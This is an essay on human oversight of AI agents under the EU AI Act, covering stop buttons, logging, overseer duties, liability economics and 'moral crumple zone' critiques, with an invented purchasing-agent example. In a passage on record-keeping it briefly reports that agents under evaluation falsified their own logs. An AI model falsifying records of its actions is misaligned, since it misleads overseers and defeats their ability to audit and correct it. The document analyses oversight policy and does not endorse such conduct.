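# Human oversight of AI as deterrence and accountability when no one can react in time

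## What oversight laws require besides a stop button

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person, the overseer, the job of watching an AI system and the power to overrule it or switch it off. Some laws now require this. The best known is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Laws like this create an intervention right, meaning a legally required power for the overseer to override, interrupt or stop the system.

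Some AI systems act faster than any overseer can respond. Suppose a furniture maker uses a purchasing agent, a program that checks stock levels and orders parts from suppliers without asking anyone first. One night a supplier starts listing screws singly instead of by the box. The agent misreads the change and places 6,000 orders in four minutes. The first alert reaches the overseer in the fifth minute. The overseer presses stop and the agent halts immediately, but the orders have already gone out and most of the suppliers' systems have confirmed them.

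Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that agents which place orders or execute transactions may do things no one can undo, with no clearly defined "safe state" to go back to. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists emergency kill switches and rollbacks among the tools that might not be effective against agents. A car's emergency brake poses the same problem on a smaller scale. It acts too fast for a driver to correct, as Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, but a person can still adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

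One answer is that a stop button is useful mostly because of what a company must set up to provide it. A company that must give someone the power to stop a system has to choose, train and authorize that person, and it needs records that would later show what happened. Together with liability for the harm, the named persons, records and documented authority form an accountability infrastructure, which makes it possible to hold someone to account for what a system did. Five articles of the AI Act determine how much of this infrastructure EU law requires.

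### Who owes the duties, and for which systems

The Act assigns most duties to either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of Article 3, which defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. In the invented case, the software company that sold the agent is the provider and the furniture maker is the deployer.

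The furniture maker would probably owe none of the duties below, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems count as high-risk because of what people use them for, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Other systems count because they are safety components in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Ordering screws falls into neither group, but some agents may count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as covering agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, which would presumably include an agent that sorted job applications.

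### Article 14: the overseer's five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, places the main duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, such as an alarm that sounds when orders pass the daily norm. It can also identify suitable measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rota for watching the dashboard overnight. The provider may use either kind or both, but must settle the measures before the system reaches the market or goes into service.

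The provider must also deliver the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
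- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Only the last two involve stepping in. The others concern knowledge an overseer must already have when the alert sounds. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on halting AI agents, identifies item (e) as the only place where the Act requires providers to build in the capacity to halt. The article also finds no rule on who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows when the halt comes too late. The furniture maker's overseer stopped the agent too late, so that case falls within this gap.

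According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, but that person does not have to be present. Baum and Laux distinguish people who act as a gate, because the system cannot produce a decision without them, from people who act as a switch, because the system runs by default and they can only redirect it. The stop button is a switch. Article 14 requires a gate only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

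What the Act requires for fast systems depends largely on how the word "effectively" is read. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent is not effective enough on its own, providers must also design it so that people can set limits in advance. On that reading, a purchasing agent would need something like a cap on orders per hour, and the bad night would have ended after a few dozen orders. On a looser reading, a working stop button is enough. The strict reading seems closer to the wording, but a provider could cite "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue for the looser one. The paper also leaves open whether the provider or the deployer should be accountable for setting the limits.

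### Articles 12, 19 and 26: records and people

The provider is also responsible for record-keeping. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so the logging has to be in place before anyone switches the system on. The logs are meant to help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Proving fault is not a stated purpose, but logs kept for these purposes could well help a claimant.

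Providers must keep the logs they control under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A supplier who went to court in the eighth month could find that the log had been deleted, and the company would have to defend only its view of what period was suitable.

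The logs may also lack information a claimant needs. Article 12 sets minimum log contents, including the identity of the people who checked the result, only for the biometric systems just described. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs typically capture inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log of the furniture maker's night could record every order to the second but omit who the overseer was and when they saw the alert.

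The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It sets no separate deadline, but a deployer that starts using a system without such a person is in breach from the first day. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Once the system is running, the deployer must monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty to suspend use is separate from the stop button and applies to the organisation whether or not its overseer pressed the button in time.

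Article 26 does not, however, require the deployer to record the overseer's name or document the overseer's authority. For providers, Article 11, which the EU amended in July 2026 through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires technical documentation demonstrating that the system meets all the requirements in that article's section of the Act, including Article 14. Most deployers will presumably also keep a record of who oversees what. But the named person and the documented authority, two of the four parts of an accountability infrastructure, would then depend largely on the deployer's wish to prove compliance.

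### Article 99: who pays

Fines enforce the other duties. SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties* puts the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties under Article 16 at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 16, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* quotes it, requires providers to ensure that their systems comply with the section containing Articles 12 and 14. A provider can therefore be fined for a missing log or stop procedure even if no harm follows. The same maximum applies to deployers who breach Article 26. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion faces a fine of up to EUR 60 million. For small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones, the 2026 amendment sets the maximum at the lower of the two figures.

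National governments write the detailed penalty rules and must notify the European Commission of them by the date they take effect. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. When one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, generally supervises the system. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations, order a company to retain data, and impose fines.

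The penalties in Article 99 apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. An employee who serves as overseer is not an operator, so the Act itself does not fine them, though other laws might still apply. The fines also do not compensate anyone (those that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget), so a supplier left with worthless orders would have to seek compensation under contract or liability law.

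### Prevention is the stated aim

Article 14's official purpose is risk prevention rather than accountability. Under its second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Fink, a legal scholar whom *The Law of Stop* cites, therefore finds that the paragraph treats the overseer as a "fail safe". By that standard, oversight failed on the furniture maker's night, because the overseer stepped in after the orders had left.

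The claim that the button had its effect earlier, by forcing the company to prepare, is a reasonable interpretation of what the duty achieves, though the Act does not state it. Deterrence is the effect of expected sanctions or damages on conduct before any harm happens. It is one way of preventing risk, and the demand for dissuasive penalties fits it well. But defending Article 14 on this ground assumes that companies under such duties behave more carefully. If they do not, the duty fails to meet the aim set out in the article's second paragraph.

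### The dates, and why the evidence must come from elsewhere

No one can yet check that claim on Article 14, because the article does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Cooley, a law firm, calculates the delays at 16 and 12 months. Lawmakers postponed the articles because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on logging, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The companion standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft in September.

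Results will come in later than even those dates suggest. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This gives providers some reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. Some companies will prepare early, and their preparations may be worth studying, but no authority can yet fine anyone for breaching Article 14 and no court can yet rule on what "effectively" means.

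The evidence has to come from fields that already impose similar duties and from incidents that AI agents have already caused. Finance has rules on responsible managers, several industries have to keep records, and trading firms have long had to maintain a kill function, which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

There are three views on what such evidence should show. Defenders of oversight duties hold that the duties work before anything goes wrong, because a company that must choose, train and empower an overseer, and keep records, expects to answer for failures and takes more care. Critics hold that the duties produce paperwork and a scapegoat who absorbs responsibility for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports Fink's term for this person, a "liability sponge". Advocates of direct liability would make the company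 pay for harm its system causes, whether or not a person was overseeing it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due in national law by 9 December 2026, already gives this approach some support.

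## The case that oversight duties work before anything goes wrong

The furniture maker's overseer pressed stop in the fifth minute, too late to save anything. Defenders of oversight duties can accept this because their argument is about the months before, when the software company was deciding how its agent should read price lists and the furniture maker was deciding whether to let it order without approval. Both companies had time to think, and defenders argue that they would have chosen differently if they had expected to be held accountable for a failure.

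### What a company needs before it can stop anything

To stop an agent, an overseer has to know that it exists and which one it is. The furniture maker, for example, may run one agent for screws, another for timber and a third that chases invoices. Many companies apparently do not know which agents they are running. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations discovered unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for taking agents out of service. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the paper treats its numbers as rough. It proposes a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

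Two copies of the same agent can do different things, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes linking each identifier to the model version and settings the agent was using, and including the identifier in every log entry.

The overseer may also need to find the agent's owner, who knows what the agent is for and what will break if it stops. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), people who manage AI in large organisations say they fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to press the kill switch.

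Someone must also have the job of pressing the stop button. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. He lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Everyone there was allowed to press the button, but nobody had a particular duty to do so until a transit employee arrived.

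The same article examines some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and finds no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 it retained. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal. Somebody had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Documented authority would therefore probably have helped more with a biased scoring system than with a purchasing agent.

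The overseer also needs a record of what the agent has done, to judge whether to stop it and what to undo. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for logs that let investigators reconstruct the whole sequence of events, including intermediate results and messages between agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an agent should never write its own log. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating falsified their logs.

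A supplier who goes to court over 6,000 unwanted orders will want the same facts: which agent placed them, who owned it, who could have stopped it and what it did that night. The furniture maker has already gathered much of the evidence for the supplier's case by preparing to stop the agent. Article 12(3) of the EU's algorithmic trading rules likewise links the kill function to identifying who is responsible for each order.

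### How this could change decisions made months earlier

When an AI system acts too fast for anyone to step in, oversight depends on what people do beforehand because they expect to be held responsible. Suppose that in March an engineer at the software company tells the release manager that the agent never checks whether a price is per screw or per box. If nobody has to record the exchange, the manager can release the agent in April and the warning gets lost in an email thread.

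Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the company record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. The record would name any manager who overrode the engineer. Many managers would then rather add a cap on orders per hour, which would work even when no one was watching.

A record like this can also make people too cautious. If reviewers judged decisions only by their outcomes, managers might protect themselves by turning down useful but risky projects, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge a decision by whether the manager disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. They would also keep the challenger's name out of the public summary, so that a junior engineer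 could object without being punished for it.

The argument holds only if accountability leads to something like the cap. If the furniture maker responds to its new duties by hiring a second person to watch the dashboard at night, its suppliers are no better off. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which detects failures, remedies them or creates "incentives for future prevention". They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires some form of control. One of their examples is the fuel injector pump, which works too quickly for a person to supervise, so engineers build the limits into the machine.

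Designing a kill switch may prompt some of the right questions. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a kill switch that shuts a system down on certain events requires someone to anticipate and specify those events, which will often be impossible for agents in novel situations. This limit is real but narrower than it seems, because a designer can ask how many orders in an hour would be too many without foreseeing that a supplier will switch from selling boxes of screws to selling single screws.

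### Why require a stop at all

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the law need not require a stop button. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as four separate principles, and a law could require the first two without the others. Michael Santoro, writing about AI in crisis response, argues that effective governance depends on design choices and accountability structures rather than on human override.

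The defenders' best reply is probably that anyone can test whether an agent can be stopped. An inspector could ask the furniture maker to halt one named agent and time how long it takes. If the register is out of date or the owner has left, the drill fails and the inspector sees the problem. If nobody uses the register, it can be out of date for years without anyone noticing. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar demand, and call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

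This reply supports requiring drills by law. Article 14 requires a stop procedure but not drills, so a company could meet its wording with a button and a register that nobody had ever tested together.

### Who should answer for a fast system

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play alongside a machine, including correcting errors, giving reasons for decisions, slowing a system down and keeping a job. Another is accountability, where the person is there so that someone is legally liable, morally responsible or otherwise accountable for what the system decides. This role responds to the worry that people will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to escape responsibility for the results.

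Crootof and colleagues say the person in this role might legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who reads a program's recommendation and then chooses the treatment can meet all four requirements. The furniture maker's overseer had the power to stop the agent, but received no information until the fifth minute and by then had no time. The critics' main charge is that companies may blame such a person anyway, and the defence of oversight duties cannot rest on that blame.

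The case for deterrence has to rest on someone other than the overseer, such as the manager who approved the agent's release in April and had time to act. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, which excludes that manager. They also read the oversight duty in the 2021 draft of the AI Act as having both corrective and dignitary goals, meaning that it aims to catch errors and to treat people with respect. If that is right, accountability is at best a side benefit of the duty.

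Philosophers can hold the manager responsible through an argument called tracing, which bases responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car at the time, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends tracing to machines that many people design and use.

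Their premise is that responsibility needs control, and they take their account of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, a person controls an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and if the person has taken responsibility for the process as their own. For autonomous systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who:

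- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to act close to the moment of harm. For example, pilots normally defer to collision avoidance systems in split-second emergencies, but they are supposed to check beforehand that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to the skipped check. If the pilot did nothing wrong, it may trace further back to the designers, who have their own duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

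The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the software company's engineers know that the agent ignores units but assume that customers are watching it. The furniture maker's purchasing manager accepts responsibility for the agent but believes that it handles units correctly. Then nobody both understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case, with programmers and commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

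Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, and Article 26 requires that they have training and authority. Together, these duties could help close such a gap, but only if the training covered the units. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also caution that a strict legal duty may not be enough, because commanders without sufficient training and experience may not feel that a system's actions are theirs. They see tracing as more than a way to find someone to blame afterwards, because it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm.

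The tracing condition differs from the tracing probability, which is the chance that someone traces a harm to the responsible company and proves it. If an engineer at the software company understood the flaw and expected to be blamed for it, the condition would hold. But a supplier with no access to the engineer's emails might still have almost no chance of proving that the company was responsible.

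### Who makes the argument

None of these works states the whole defence, but Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest. They propose a named owner for every agent, a record that exists before the decision takes effect, and consequences attached to that record. Without consequences, they write, "the name is decoration". But they write mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced models, and they would not count a stop in the fifth minute as control, because they hold that an action nobody can reverse is controlled only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand. They also concede that none of the theories they draw on establishes that their measures will work.

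Several parts of the argument appear in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper suggests that users are less likely to cause harm with an agent if others can probably trace the harm to them. It notes that whoever hosts agents may need to know roughly which ones are running to shut them down. It also suggests that making companies accountable for harm even after they have lost control of an agent could push them to develop better controls. That last idea is close to the core of the argument, though OpenAI offers it as a possibility, without evidence.

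*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to software design. It argues that accountability has to rest with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the system, and that oversight makes accountability "a proactive design objective". Its user study, mostly of students, tested whether the proposed method helps people write better oversight requirements. It did not test whether the resulting systems caused less harm.

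Other writers on oversight have different aims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for instance, treats it as a safety layer that ideally prevents bad outcomes. An article in JOLT Digest gives a short and fairly complete summary of the case for oversight laws. It describes their logic as placing a person there to intervene and absorb responsibility, with an incentive to put safety mechanisms in place, but objects that the laws require the person's presence without giving them the capacity to do the job. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, finds that scholars give oversight several purposes, including locating responsibility, and that the value of these purposes is difficult to demonstrate.

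### What the provider saves by being careful

Economists have a standard model of how expected consequences change behaviour. In a 1968 article on crime, Gary Becker described an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. In this model, a one-in-ten chance of a EUR 10 million fine deters about as much as a certain fine of EUR 1 million. Steven Shavell applied similar reasoning to accidents, arguing that companies take a precaution when it costs less than the liability they expect it to prevent.

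Take a provider whose agent has a 10% chance each year of causing EUR 100 million of harm to other people. A safeguard, such as a hard limit on orders, costs EUR 2 million a year and cuts the chance to 4%. Expected harm falls from EUR 10 million to EUR 4 million, so the safeguard saves EUR 6 million for a cost of 2 million and is clearly worth having. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

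The provider, however, saves only the part of the harm that it expects to pay for. If it would have to pay in full whenever someone proved the case, its yearly saving is:

saving = tracing probability × (10% − 4%) × EUR 100 million

With a tracing probability of 0.2, the safeguard would save the provider EUR 1.2 million, less than it costs, so the provider does not buy it. At 0.6, it would save EUR 3.6 million, and the provider buys it. The saving equals the cost at a probability of one third. The overseer does not intervene in either case, but harm is less likely in the second because the provider has already bought the safeguard.

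The same arithmetic shows why a law might have to require good records. At 0.2, without the safeguard, the provider expects to pay EUR 2 million a year in damages. At 0.6, with the safeguard, it expects to pay EUR 2.4 million in damages plus EUR 2 million for the safeguard. Better records therefore cost it an extra EUR 2.4 million a year, not counting the cost of the records themselves. The total cost of harm and precaution falls from EUR 10 million to EUR 6 million, but the provider has little reason to keep the records voluntarily because the gains go to everyone else.

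Lawmakers could try to raise the damages instead. If victims can prove only one case in five, damages of five times the harm would restore the full incentive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* applies the same rule to contracts, where full compensation requires a promised payment of at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. But that payment is limited by what courts will enforce and by the provider's capital. In the example, it would have to be EUR 500 million. Better records have the strong advantage of not requiring such a payment.

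Fines for breaching the oversight duties could also help, because an authority can impose them before any harm occurs. At a tracing probability of 0.2, the provider's saving falls EUR 0.8 million short of the safeguard's price. If going without the safeguard were itself a breach, with a fine of EUR 15 million, a yearly chance of just over 5% of being fined would close the gap. Whether it is a breach of Article 14 depends on whether "effectively" means that a fast system must have limits set in advance.

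### Two ways the incentive fails

Good records may not be enough. In the last three rows of the table, the tracing probability stays at 0.6 and only the amount the provider would actually pay changes.

| Situation | Tracing probability | Provider pays if the case is proved | Yearly saving | Buys the EUR 2 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak records | 0.2 | EUR 100 million | EUR 1.2 million | No |
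| Good records | 0.6 | EUR 100 million | EUR 3.6 million | Yes |
| Half the liability falls on others | 0.6 | EUR 50 million | EUR 1.8 million | No |
| Provider can pay only EUR 40 million | 0.6 | EUR 40 million | EUR 1.44 million | No |

Half the liability might fall on others because a court splits it between the provider and the deployer, or because the contract passes it on. The deployer's half may still make the deployer more careful. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model the choice between making AI developers and AI operators liable, and find that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. A furniture maker cannot usefully monitor 6,000 orders in four minutes, but it could perhaps set its own spending limit if the software allowed one.

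The other failure is the judgment-proof problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* credits Shavell, among others, with showing that when a company's assets are worth less than the harm it causes, it can lose no more than those assets, whatever a court awards. In the example, the provider would need about EUR 56 million at stake before the safeguard paid for itself. Insurance can raise the amount a company can pay, but some insurers began excluding generative AI in January 2026.

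Some companies use a second AI system to check the first, and the tracing probability can then also be lower than it appears from the records. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the chance of establishing a failure falls when the two systems draw on the same underlying model, because they share some of their errors. If shared errors halved a tracing probability of 0.6, the provider would save EUR 1.8 million and again do without the safeguard.

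### What the dispute turns on

The model treats the provider as a single person making a calculation. In a real company, the engineer knows about the units, the release manager has a deadline, and the legal department will pay any damages from another budget several years later. Naming a responsible person might draw the expected damages to the attention of someone who can still change the design, or it might only add a name to the paperwork. The first question is therefore whether naming people changes a firm's choices.

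*Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, reports that accountability improves people's task performance and how they process information. That finding applies to overseers while they work, and the purchasing agent's overseer had nothing useful to do until it was too late. The defence needs accountability to have a similar effect on the people who approve designs and releases, and research on accountable individuals does not settle whether it does.

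A duty to keep records changes a company's conduct only if it raises the tracing probability enough to make some further safeguard worth its price. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would not make the provider buy this safeguard, but it would justify buying an equally effective one that cost less than EUR 1.8 million. If the tracing probability was already 0.5 before the law required any records, the provider would have bought the safeguard anyway.

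Whether the software company pays for the loss matters just as much. If the contract leaves the loss with the furniture maker, the software company has no financial reason to stop its agent from confusing a screw with a box, even if the furniture maker names an overseer and keeps perfect logs and the supplier can prove every one of the 6,000 orders.

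## The case that the overseer takes the blame and the company is protected

After the bad night, the suppliers want to know who let 6,000 orders through. The furniture maker can easily answer that it put a trained overseer in charge of the agent, with a stop button and the authority to use it, and that the overseer pressed the button too late. This answer is true, but it leaves out why the software company sold an agent that ignored units and why the furniture maker let the agent order without a limit. Critics of oversight duties expect most investigations to end with this answer.

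### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised, but public accounts focused on their mistakes.

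This criticism is about safety as well as fairness. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that blaming the operator can allow a faulty system to stay in use. If courts and the public blame only the overseer, the provider expects to pay for less of the harm and has less reason to fix the agent.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They are 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 documents about risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

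Green first finds that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain more people, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. There is some counterevidence, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

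Most of these officials had time to think, so the finding should hold even more strongly for an agent that finishes its task before its overseer hears of a problem. Defenders of oversight duties can concede this, but it is harder for them to accept Green's second finding, that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look safe to adopt and let vendors and agency leaders shift accountability to frontline staff.

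In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it anyway. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

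The second finding rests on a handful of cases like this one, and Green does not measure how often the operator alone takes the blame. Green's proposed remedy is also closer to the defenders' view than the criticism suggests. Both rely on preparation, but Green would require an agency to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm as planned before adopting it. The agency would also have to justify the algorithm in writing and win public approval. An agency that wanted a purchasing agent like the furniture maker's could not show that an overseer would catch the orders in time, so it would need some other safeguard.

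### A duty that nobody can perform

Htin makes a legal argument from the same limits in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in Harvard's JOLT Digest. If a regulator requires a task that a person cannot reliably perform, Htin argues, it is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

The argument uses the Learned Hand formula, a common test of negligence in American law. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital uses a program that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for people to see. No doctor can check the program's answer, so B is practically infinite, and under the formula a doctor who fails to catch an error is not negligent. Htin worries that courts will have no clear idea of what a reasonable overseer could have done and will infer from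 the accident itself that someone must have failed to take a precaution.

Htin cites no survey of judgments showing whether courts do this. The argument also works differently under the AI Act, which places its duties on companies. If nobody can effectively oversee a fast agent, the provider that sells it as a high-risk system breaches Article 14 and is liable for the fine. An impossible duty would protect the company only if authorities and courts accepted a trained person with a button as proof of compliance.

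### When courts accept the structure as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American courts came to accept such proof in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Companies responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these changed who got hired and promoted, but others were mostly for show, which is known as symbolic compliance. Judges came to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. In a 2011 study of about a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges' deference to these structures grew over time.

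Green describes a court ruling that follows a similar pattern. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias. It relied on judges' discretion to address them and required a list of warnings to accompany the scores. Green objects that judges often use such discretion in punitive and racially biased ways, so it was a poor answer to the concerns.

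Article 14 leaves room for the same thing to happen, because it requires "effective" oversight without defining it. Technical standards will supply much of the detail, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If the standard requires only a training plan and a stop button, rather than evidence that overseers can stop a system in time, a company could comply on paper with oversight that has no chance of working. Edelman's evidence comes from another country and another field of law, so it shows a risk rather than a likely outcome.

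### Easy to blame, hard to explain

An overseer who has only a stop button is also convenient to blame, for a reason that Chiodo and colleagues set out using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They treat an AI system as a program that can pause to consult a person, and classify systems by how far the person's answers can change the result. Their example is a program that plans a driver's route:

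- In trivial monitoring, the program offers one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
- In endpoint action, it offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In involved interaction, it consults the driver repeatedly, from the choice of destination to the number of stops.

Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off between explaining what happened technically and attributing legal responsibility for it. A route planned through many questions is easier to explain because each question reveals something about what the program is doing, but after a long exchange it is harder to say whether the driver or the program caused a bad result. With trivial monitoring, the driver's part is obvious but the program's reasoning stays hidden.

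The furniture maker's overseer was doing trivial monitoring. Anyone can confirm that the overseer pressed the button in the fifth minute, but finding out why the agent placed the orders takes an investigation. A company in a hurry to close the matter can easily blame the overseer and skip the investigation.

The trade-off is probably less strict than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. They define the three arrangements mathematically but argue for the trade-off only in words, and their argument counts only the explanation gained by consulting a person. A good log could show that the agent read a price per screw as a price per box, even if no one had answered any questions. Good records would then clarify the machine's part without making the overseer's part any less clear.

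Chiodo and colleagues also think that trivial monitoring alone would not count as "effective" under Article 14, and they favour involved interaction. That may suit a credit decision, but an agent that places 1,500 orders a minute cannot involve a person in each order without losing its speed.

### Whom people blame in experiments

If critics are right, adding an overseer should draw blame away from the company. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Participants judged wrongful actions by AI systems and robots, some supervised and some fully autonomous. When the system was supervised, they rated the supervisor as more responsible and more deserving of punishment, and the other potentially liable parties as less so.

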